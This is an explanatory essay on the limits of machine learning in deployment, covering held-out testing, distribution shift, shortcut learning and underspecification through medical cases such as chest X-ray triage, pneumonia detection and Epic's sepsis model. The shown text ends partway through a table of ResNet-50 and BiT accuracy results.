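# Limits of AI and Machine Learning as a Source of Unexpected Real-World Impacts

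## What are the limits of machine learning, and when is an impact unexpected?

Machine learning is a way of building software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Speech recognition, machine translation, medical image reading and chatbots all depend on it. Its limits are well studied, and many of them arise because developers test a system on cases that resemble the ones they built it from, while other people then use it on cases that may not. Deployment is this use of a system on real cases, with real consequences. An impact is unexpected when the people who built or deployed the system had not anticipated its kind, its place or its scale.

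A useful example is a hospital tool that analyses each chest X-ray as it arrives and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still writes the report. Patients in England have more than eight million chest X-rays a year, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, and only 1.4 percent of those requested by primary care doctors involve lung cancer. Radiology departments are short of staff, so without the tool an image showing a tumour can wait in a queue with about seventy that don't.

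### From examples to a fitted model

To build such a tool, developers start with past X-rays for which somebody already knows the answer. Each example pairs an input (the image) with a label (suspicious or not). A computer stores the image as a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each point. A colour photograph only 200 points square contains 120,000 such numbers (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021, *Dive into Deep Learning*). Nobody knows how to write a rule that turns numbers like these into the right label. Radiologists can often tell which label is right, but they cannot spell out the steps they use to do it.

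Developers therefore write a flexible program with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which Zhang and colleagues compare to knobs. At random settings the program is useless. A learning algorithm takes a batch of examples, compares the program's outputs with the labels, and turns each knob slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, a single number that measures how badly the program does on the examples. It repeats this many times. Once the developers stop the process and leave the knobs at their final settings, they have a model.

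When a model is said to have learned to recognise cancer, the training procedure has found settings that give a low loss on a particular set of images. People chose what that loss would count. Their choice matters because a program that never flagged anything would be correct on 98.6 percent of the X-rays from primary care, and would score well under a loss that treats all errors alike.

### What a good test score guarantees

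A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones, because a flexible model can come close to memorising the examples it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues compare such a model to a student who memorises the practice questions and then falters in the final exam. Developers guard against this with a held-out test, which measures the model's error on examples they never used to adjust its parameters.

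Getting from that measurement to a statement about future patients takes an assumption. Statisticians picture a population of cases from which the training examples came, the training distribution, and assume that the held-out cases and the future ones are independent draws from the same population. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write out the two quantities involved. The empirical error is the average over the *n* held-out cases:

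$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(f(x_i), y_i\right)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is an image and *y* is its label. In the simplest case, ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error, *R(f)*, is the same average over the whole population, which nobody can observe. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that the empirical error is a valid measure of the expected error if the held-out cases played no part in making the model, are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough.

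How many is enough has a precise answer. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the standard bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$R(f) \leq \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Suppose the X-ray model is wrong on 6 percent of 1,000 held-out images. With δ at 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the expected error is at most 10.3 percent. With 10,000 images, the margin shrinks to 1.4 points.

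The formula does not refer to how the model works. As *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) points out, the bound holds for any model, learning algorithm and training set. A large part of its appeal is that developers can test a model that nobody understands. But the same paper makes clear that the test cases must come from the true target distribution, and that no calculation can establish whether they do, because that depends on how people collected the data.

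D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the held-out test as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Good aggregate performance can hide failures in a small group. If one group of patients accounts for 2 percent of the X-rays, the model could misread half of theirs and add only one percentage point to the overall error rate. An average error rate also doesn't reflect how much harm each error does. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model that gives a mushroom a 20 percent chance of being a deadly death cap. The mushroom is probably safe, but eating it would be foolish because a mistake could be fatal.

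A model's test score is evidence only about cases from the same distribution as its training data. If the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to see younger patients, the model may still work well, but the old score is no longer evidence that it will. Researchers call this difference between training cases and cases in use "distribution shift". *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) observes that when training and test data share a distribution, every correlation in one reappears in the other. So even without distribution shift, a coincidence in the training images can raise the test score just as a real sign of disease does.

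According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, although the ranking of models often does. A hospital comparing two X-ray models' scores can probably learn more about which model is better than about how often the better one will be wrong on its own patients. Large language models are even harder to evaluate this way. Developers train them on vast collections of web text, so an evaluator usually cannot tell whether a model has already seen the test questions or something close to them. People also use the same model for almost any task.

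### How ordinary software differs

*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) compares two small functions. One computes a tax deduction, and its documentation cites the section of the tax code that determines the right result, so a tester can check any output against that text. The other transcribes speech from an audio file. Its purpose is easy to state, but no document specifies which output is correct, or good enough, for each recording. Engineers instead ask whether it works well enough, on average, on some test data. A wrong deduction is a defect that a programmer can trace and repair, whereas a wrong transcription may be one of the errors that everyone had already accepted by judging the function on its average performance.

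Appendix B of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), lists risks that are new or greater in AI compared with traditional software. Several follow directly from learning by example. The data may misrepresent the setting in which people will use the system, or become outdated. Changes during training, including unintended ones, may fundamentally alter performance. Other entries concern testing. Developers have trouble determining what to test, and more trouble predicting how large pre-trained models will fail. The last entry is an inability to predict or detect side effects "beyond statistical measures", which closely matches the limit of a held-out test, since such a test measures statistical performance but not side effects in use.

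Kästner adds that ordinary software projects rarely have complete specifications either, and that engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable components. Machine learning differs because people use it when they cannot write the specification. A hospital would not need example X-rays to train a model if someone could write the rules for reading them.

### The model and the system around it

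Building safely with an unreliable component requires attention to everything attached to it. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which a model becomes only with further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission applies this distinction to AI agents, which typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems because they usually have some kind of interface. In the hospital, the model only turns an image into an output, while the system also includes the software that reorders the list, the screen, the radiologist, and the procedures for handling a flag.

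Kästner's chapter *From Models to Systems* borrows the example of a smart toaster whose model picks the toasting time. The model will eventually pick a very bad time, but a thermal fuse that cuts the power when the toaster overheats prevents a fire whatever the model's output. A buyer therefore cannot use the model's accuracy alone to judge whether the toaster is safe.

It also cannot show a hospital whether the tool will help. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial published in March 2026 as *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, covered 93,326 X-rays. The AI was available throughout, and the researchers randomised by day whether its flags changed the order of the queue. The flags sped up the radiologists' reports, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. But patients did not measurably benefit. The median time to a CT scan, the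 more detailed follow-up, was 53 days with or without prioritisation. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Nick Woznitza, the principal investigator, had expected faster reports to lead to faster diagnoses. In Nottingham University Hospitals' *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis, says research study*, he attributes the bottleneck to the steps after the report: telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic appointment and the meeting of specialists. The trial did not change the usual care pathway, so it provides little evidence about what the same tool might achieve in a hospital that reorganised care around the tool's flags.

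### Three kinds of surprise

Sometimes the kind of failure is itself unknown. Engineers commonly treated models with equal test scores as interchangeable, and the usual view of deployment failures implied that two identically trained models would share the same defects. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the initial parameter values. The models had matching scores on held-out data but diverged on tests of particular behaviours in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. The researchers attributed this to underspecification, in which many models fit the same data equally well, and called it a distinct failure mode. Theorists already knew that this could happen, but the field had neglected what it meant for deployment, which was the new part of the work.

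A familiar kind of failure can also appear where nobody expected it. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the skin around lesions they judged cancerous, and the marks appeared in the training photographs. In use, the model would help doctors make that judgement, so the ink would not yet be there. Researchers knew well that models pick up incidental cues, but nobody had thought to look for this one.

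An impact can also be unexpected when people know about a failure and where it occurs but misjudge its consequences. Radiologists and AI X-ray tools sometimes disagree, and the LungIMPACT researchers planned to measure how often. For 53 of the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer, the AI flagged the X-ray but the radiology report identified no abnormality. These 53 people waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. The researchers want an urgent investigation of this group, which suggests that they did not expect such a long wait. The disagreement may not have caused all of the delay, since a tumour that is hard to see on an X-ray may also be slow to confirm.

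Unexpected impacts can occur without an error. At the hotel site Booking.com, more accurate predictions of what travellers wanted sometimes reduced sales. Kästner reports that the team guessed customers found it creepy when the site seemed to know plans they had not shared.

Of these cases, only underspecification required a new explanation. The others came from limits that any introductory course covers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, warn in their opening chapter about a skin cancer model trained without images of black skin. Such warnings are too general to include the details that cause a failure in a particular clinic, but somebody usually knows those details. The surgeon knows about the ink, and the booking office knows how long patients wait for a scan. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), people in charge of one part of an AI project often cannot see or control the other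 parts, which makes impacts hard to anticipate reliably. Whether an impact is unexpected therefore depends on whom the developers talked to as well as on what researchers know.

In risk mapping, an organisation tries to identify and document where it will use a system, what the system's limits are and whom it could affect. It does this before deployment and again as things change. In NIST's framework, which the agency is now revising, this work is called Map and informs an initial decision about whether to build or deploy the system.

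## Why do systems fail when conditions change?

A hospital that installs an X-ray model needs to know how often it will be wrong on the hospital's own patients. Let *P* stand for the training distribution and *Q* for the population of cases on which the hospital will use the model. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the error in deployment as the error on the training distribution plus the difference that the change makes:

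$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P \to Q}(f)$$

The equation is true by definition, since Δ is the gap between the two error rates. It is useful because it separates what a held-out test measures from what it leaves out. All the held-out cases come from *P*, so the test estimates the first term but not the second, Δ. A larger test would only make the estimate of the first term more precise. With a million held-out images, the margin of error on that term would shrink to about 0.14 percentage points.

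### What can change between training and use

Each case has an input *X*, such as an image, and an outcome *Y*, such as disease or no disease. Researchers classify distribution shifts by what changes in the relation between *X* and *Y* and what stays fixed.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, $P(X)$ | How likely each outcome is for a given input, $P(Y \mid X)$ | The hospital buys a scanner that produces grainier images |
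| Label shift | How common each outcome is, $P(Y)$ | What cases with each outcome look like, $P(X \mid Y)$ | A tool built in a chest clinic moves to general practice, where fewer patients are ill |
| Concept shift | How likely each outcome is for a given input, $P(Y \mid X)$ | Nothing in particular | The hospital starts to count smaller nodules as suspicious, so the same image gets a different label |

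Most real changes fit more than one row. A hospital that begins to screen people without symptoms will see younger patients, fewer tumours and smaller tumours at the same time. Zhao warns that the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable. For example, calling the new scanner a covariate shift assumes that an image that meant "healthy" on the old machine still means "healthy" on the new one. That assumption is false if grain in the new images hides small tumours.

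### How a rarer disease produces more false alarms

Label shift can do a lot of damage without changing the error rate. Suppose the X-ray model flags 90 percent of the images that show the disease (its sensitivity) and leaves 90 percent of the other images unflagged (its specificity).

In a chest clinic where 10 percent of patients have the disease, the model flags 90 of the 100 sick patients in every 1,000. It also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so half of its 180 alarms are correct.

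Now the tool moves to general practice, where 1 percent of patients are ill. Of 1,000 patients, 10 have the disease and the model flags 9. It also flags 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Only 9 of the 108 alarms are correct, or about 8 percent. In general:

$$\text{share of correct alarms} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

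The model correctly classifies 900 of the 1,000 patients in both places, so its accuracy stays at 90 percent and Δ, measured by the ordinary error rate, is zero. But the radiologist used to find disease in one of every two patients the model flagged, and now finds it in one of every twelve. Whether this change appears in the figures depends on which errors the developers chose to count.

A change in prevalence alone is the easiest kind of shift to handle. Sensitivity and specificity carry over because ill patients still look the same, so a hospital that knows its own prevalence can calculate in advance how likely an alarm is to be correct.

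### Why every method needs an assumption

This calculation is not possible for other shifts. Zhao gives a short proof that no learning method can guarantee good results on kinds of input that never occurred in training. Suppose no training image came from a certain type of scanner, but 20 percent of the images in the new hospital do. Suppose also that there are two possible worlds, in which images from the familiar scanners have the same correct diagnoses but every image from the unfamiliar scanner has opposite ones. The training data are identical in both worlds, so any method will produce the same model in both. Each answer the model gives on an unfamiliar image is wrong in one of the two worlds. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 20 percent, so in at least one world it is wrong on at least 10 percent of the hospital's images.

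Doctors expect pneumonia to look much the same whichever machine took the image. That expectation comes from medicine and physics, and the training images cannot confirm it.

A bound that Zhao takes from the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and collaborators shows what an assumption has to supply. For a model *h* chosen from some class of models,

$$\epsilon_Q(h) \leq \epsilon_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(P, Q) + \lambda^*$$

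where ε is the error rate. The middle term compares the inputs. Take any two models in the class and count how often they disagree with each other on the old cases and on the new ones; half of *d* is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair produces. The last term, λ*, is the lowest combined error that any single model in the class could reach on both populations. A hospital can estimate the middle term from its own unlabelled X-rays. It cannot estimate λ* without labels, and if no single model suits both populations, λ* is large however alike the images look. Much of the work on generalisation consists of finding reasons to believe that λ* is small.

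### Shortcuts, and why training rewards them

Even on familiar kinds of input, a model may rely on a shortcut that will stop working when conditions change. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about, such as the surgical ink around skin lesions.

Zhao reduces the problem to a model with two features. The core feature always determines the correct label, while the other agrees with the label with a probability that varies between environments. If the second feature agrees with the label on 95 percent of the training images, a program that copies it is wrong 5 percent of the time. Its error rate on a held-out test will be the same, because the feature agrees with the label just as often there. But the program will be wrong on half the patients in a hospital where the feature agrees with the label only half the time, and on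 90 percent of them where it agrees 10 percent of the time.

Training favours such features because the loss depends on whether the program's answers are right, not on how it reached them. Signs of disease can be faint and varied, whereas a stamp in the corner of an image is sharp and nearly always in the same place, so the program can learn to use it through small adjustments to its parameters. Once those adjustments have reduced the loss, less error remains to drive training towards the signs of disease. Even a program that already responds to real signs of disease can lower its loss by adding the shortcut, which helps with ambiguous images. If the shortcut is equally reliable in every training hospital, nothing in the data shows that it could fail elsewhere.

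*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty outside medicine, in world models, which are programs that predict how an environment will respond to a robot's or game player's actions. Standard benchmarks test these programs close to their training conditions, so a program can score well either by learning how the environment works or by relying on correlations that happen to hold in the data.

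### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The best-known demonstration of a shortcut in medical imaging is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested whether such X-ray models carry over from one hospital to another. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained image-recognition networks on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images and on both together, and used the Indiana images only as an outside test.

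The main measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

The network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sources and 0.815 in Indiana. The first figure was misleading, because the same network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH when the researchers tested it on each hospital separately. The pooled score could exceed both because pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of the NIH ones. Mount Sinai supplied 91 percent of the pneumonia cases, and the NIH supplied 80 percent of the images without pneumonia. Knowing which hospital took each image was therefore enough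 to correctly rank most pairs in which one patient had pneumonia and the other did not. Zech and colleagues calculated that sorting the images by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but it was not essential. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 percent certainty. Inside Mount Sinai, a network could also tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no mistakes in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images was archived with its colours inverted, which the researchers discovered only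 when they went through the pictures by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, so even a model built and used in one hospital could predict it partly from where the X-ray was taken.

None of this proved that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a shortcut. To test that, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 percent of the patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

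| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the disease, the better the network scored at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it scored in Indiana. When the disease was equally common at the training hospitals, so that knowing the hospital did not help predict it, the two scores were almost the same. A developer who chose the training set with the best score on held-out data from the training hospitals would have chosen the one that did worst in Indiana.

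The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. The 95 percent interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Networks trained on one source alone did significantly worse on each other's patients, but not on Indiana's. Labelling also differed between hospitals. The software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so some of the gap between hospitals may be concept shift.

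The study also provides a real example of the prevalence calculation. Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold to catch about 95 percent of pneumonia cases in each test. At the pooled hospitals, where about 10 percent of images showed pneumonia, 27.9 percent of alarms were correct. In Indiana, where 1 percent of images showed pneumonia, 1.3 percent of alarms were correct. If specificity had stayed at its original 70.6 percent, the lower prevalence alone would have cut the share of correct alarms to roughly 3 percent. The rest of the drop came from specificity falling to 23 percent.

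### The Epic sepsis model

Zech and colleagues ran their test on stored images, and no patient's care depended on it. But a sepsis model sold by Epic Systems was already in use at hundreds of American hospitals when outside researchers examined it. Sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in hospital, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software keeps the patient records of a large share of US hospitals, began offering the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes using logistic regression, a far simpler technique than the image networks. Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

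Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated Epic's model on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised alerts in 18 percent of stays but still missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12 percent had sepsis. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

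In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the model's weaker results in a fourth health system to differences in how sepsis was defined and timed, rather than to the move from the original three. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies apply, and discarded scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

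The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the order predicts sepsis well in past records but comes too late to serve as a warning. That makes it a shortcut, much like the surgical ink.

Both the hospital and the definition of the outcome had changed, so the Michigan study alone cannot show how much each contributed to the drop to 0.63. Other evidence suggests that the hospital also mattered. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients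 with several conditions.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives for doctors and nurses. It would, but the model would also miss more patients with sepsis. Changing the threshold cannot raise the AUC, because the AUC summarises performance over all thresholds.

### What happened to the model afterwards

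In 2022 Epic released a second version. It uses a different technique (a large set of decision trees) and a published clinical definition of sepsis. Each hospital system can tune it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

These counts come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. The old and new versions of the model scored the same patients. Across the four systems, the new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. With each threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the new version's alarms were correct, compared with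 7 to 14 percent of the old one's.

The replacement is clearly better, but its behaviour still depends on the hospital. The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital like Michigan that used Emory's threshold would miss many more patients. Prevalence also affected the share of alarms that were correct, as the formula predicts. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the highest AUC, 0.92, and 20 percent of its alarms were correct. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUC of only 0.85, yet 26 percent of its alarms were correct, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients.

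Wong, Currey and colleagues cannot say how the new version performs without local tuning, because all four health systems had tuned it. The improvement could come from the tuning, the new technique, the new definition or all of these. Their results also leave out 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases at each health system. These patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, when the model cannot give a reliable score.

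A test at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, isolates the effect of the definition. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 encounters without showing clinicians the scores, then graded the same scores against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one used to train the model and 0.94 under the one behind hospital quality reporting. Because the patients and the model were the same each time, this nine-point gap makes it plausible that a difference in definitions also caused much of the original model's fall.

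### Drift

Distribution shift can also develop after deployment at the same site, for example when a hospital replaces its scanners, takes in different patients or adopts new treatment guidelines. This is called drift, and any of the shifts in the table can happen this way. Epic built its original model on records from 2013 to 2015, and some hospitals were still using it a decade later.

A model can cause drift itself. If sepsis alerts prompt doctors to order antibiotics and cultures sooner, the records that feed the model change. The count of sepsis cases may change too, because the usual clinical definition depends partly on those orders. An alert could then help create the label that makes it look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues describe this as a widely recognised problem without a standard solution. They were somewhat reassured that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when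 the hospitals switched to the new version, which replaced alerts doctors were already getting.

Dutta and colleagues looked for drift week by week and found none. But they watched for less than six months, and no clinician saw the scores, so the model could not alter anyone's behaviour.

### Training for robustness across environments

One remedy for training that rewards shortcuts is to change its goal. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the examples. When the examples come from several known environments, such as different hospitals, developers can set a stricter goal.

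One method, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error in the worst environment:

$$\min_f \max_e R_e(f)$$

Suppose one model is wrong on 2, 2 and 20 percent of patients in three hospitals, and another is wrong on 9, 9 and 10 percent. Ordinary training selects the first because its average error is lower, at 8 percent against 9.3. Training with the robust objective selects the second because its error rate in the worst hospital is 10 percent rather than 20.

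Risk extrapolation adds a penalty for the variance of the error between environments, which also counts against the first model. Invariant risk minimisation is stricter, requiring the network to turn each image into features for which the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment. If a stamp goes with pneumonia 90 percent of the time in one hospital and 60 percent in another, the best weight to put on the stamp differs between the two, so a network that relies on it violates this requirement.

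Another approach trains a second network to predict which hospital an image came from, and trains the first to produce features that make that prediction harder. This seems suited to the problem that Zech and colleagues found, but pneumonia may really be more common at one hospital, in which case the hospital's identity is useful information. Discarding it can make the features similar across hospitals while raising λ*, the error that no shared model can avoid.

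Each of these methods depends on the environments in the training data. Group optimisation can't protect a hospital that is missing from its list of groups, and the invariance test can't distinguish a real sign of disease from a shortcut that behaves the same way in every training environment. Zhao adds that, in comparative benchmarks, data coverage and careful tuning can matter as much as the choice of method.

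### Why robust training failed on unseen chemistry

*Beyond Scaffold Splits* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests several such objectives on models that predict how the body will absorb and break down a compound, and whether it is toxic. Drug developers use these models before they pay for laboratory tests. The usual evaluation holds out whole families of molecules that share a ring structure, or scaffold, so that close relatives of the test molecules do not appear in training. The researchers made the test harder by holding out the families whose physical and chemical properties were furthest from those of the typical molecule and which had the fewest near neighbours. As a control, they held out the same proportion of molecules, in the same kinds of groups, without selecting for remoteness.

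Error was higher on the remote molecules in all six prediction tasks, by a median of 87 percent. The worst case was a model that predicts whether a compound can pass from the blood into the brain. Its AUC fell from 0.879 to 0.409, below chance, so it tended to rank the molecules in the wrong order. Between the least and most remote fifths of the test molecules, the share that entered the brain fell from 65 to 14 percent, while the model's average prediction rose from 0.71 to 0.91. A larger network that takes the molecule's structure directly as input raised the AUC to 0.659, still far below the 0.888 it reached on the control.

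The researchers then tried four robust objectives: a variance penalty in the style of risk extrapolation, a worst-group penalty, one that emphasises the highest losses, and one they devised that combines several measures of chemical novelty. Their average effects ranged from a 0.3 percent rise in error to a 0.2 percent fall, and none was distinguishable from zero.

The earlier example of two worlds with identical training data explains this result. Three of the objectives need data divided into environments, so Zheng and colleagues sorted the training molecules into four bands, from the most ordinary to the most unusual. Such an objective can prepare a model for a new mixture of these bands, for example one with many more unusual molecules, but the remote test molecules lay outside all four. The researchers conclude that the missing data are the primary problem and the training objective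 is secondary.

The result is limited because the researchers ran each penalty at only one fixed strength and tested only their own objective on the larger network. They didn't tune the penalties against the remote molecules because that would have let the test data influence the method. The test also simulates a move into new chemistry using molecules that chemists had already measured. But the finding fits the theory closely, and there is little reason to expect a better penalty to supply information missing from the training data.

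With labelled cases from the new setting, a hospital can use an outside model as it is, tune it, or train a new one from scratch. Dong, Zhao and Lu (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift*, argue that none of these is always best, because the right choice depends on how conditions have shifted, which people seldom know in advance. They instead feed the outputs of all the candidate models into a simple final model fitted to the local cases. In tests on image recognition and on predicting deaths in intensive care, the combination matched or beat the best single option. Its guarantee covers only the cases used for fitting, so the hospital still has to hold back some of its labelled cases for testing. That test directly estimates the error in the new setting, but the estimate applies only until conditions change again.

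## Why can training produce behaviour that tests miss?

Because of underspecification, two X-ray models with the same test score can behave differently when the hospital replaces its scanner. The hospital may get one model rather than the other because of the random seed used in training, which usually sets the order of the training images.

### Many models with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues call the data, the program and the training procedure together a pipeline. They consider all the models that a pipeline could produce and that are about equally good on the training distribution. With *R_P* for the error on that distribution and ε for a small tolerance, this set is

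$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \leq \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon\}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ contains every model the program can represent. The pipeline is underspecified if $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains many different models. A held-out test estimates *R_P*, which is nearly the same for all of them, so a developer who selects by test score alone has no basis for preferring one to another. In effect, the random seed makes the choice. The set may well include a model that relies on signs of disease, but nothing steers training towards it rather than towards one that relies on a shortcut.

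Underspecification also occurs in much simpler models. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not β or *D* separately. Growth of about 10 percent a day fits a disease with a β of 1.1 and an infectious period of one day as well as it fits one with a β of 0.15 and an infectious period of 20 days. In the standard equations, the first epidemic peaks with 0.4 percent of the population infected at once and the second with 30 percent. Epidemiologists use other information to tell them apart, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

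D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data. They built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so which one a model uses barely affects its test score. All 1,000 models did about equally well on British participants. Their results on other participants varied far more, and the models' rankings in the two groups had a correlation of only 0.135.

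### Failures that every model would share

Some failures do not depend on the seed. In the skin-lesion photographs with surgical ink, the ink reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have used information missing from the photograph. A model therefore needs the ink to get the best possible score on those photographs, so any well-trained model would have the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure.

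In many other tasks, the image contains enough information to answer correctly without the shortcut. A model that ignores the shortcut can then score as well as one that uses it, and both belong to $\mathcal{F}^*$. Developers can tell the two situations apart by training several copies of the model. If all the copies fail in the same way, the data or the task is probably at fault. If some fail and others do not, the pipeline is underspecified.

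Removing the ink lowers the score on the old photographs, so developers have to accept a worse test result to get a better tool. With an underspecified pipeline, they may not have to, because a better model with the same score already exists. But finding it requires a test of something other than average performance on familiar cases.

### Three types of stress test

A stress test checks a particular behaviour that the held-out test does not. Stratified tests divide ordinary test cases into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compare performance between them. Shifted tests measure average performance on cases that differ from the training cases in a chosen way, for example because they come from a new camera.

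Contrastive tests change one detail of an input and measure how the output changes. D'Amour and colleagues used language models to score how similar "a doctor is walking" was to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". A model that does not associate the profession with either sex should give both pairs the same score. Because the sentences are otherwise identical, any gap must come from the changed word, whereas a low average score on test data that differ from the training data could have many causes.

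Testers have to choose in advance which groups, changes or details to test. D'Amour and colleagues found that models' results on one stress test often did little to predict their results on another, so passing a few tests is limited evidence that a model would pass the rest.

### Changing only the random seed

To measure underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network called BiT, which means they trained an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They tested every copy on artificially degraded ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The spread in the table is the standard deviation between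 copies, in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
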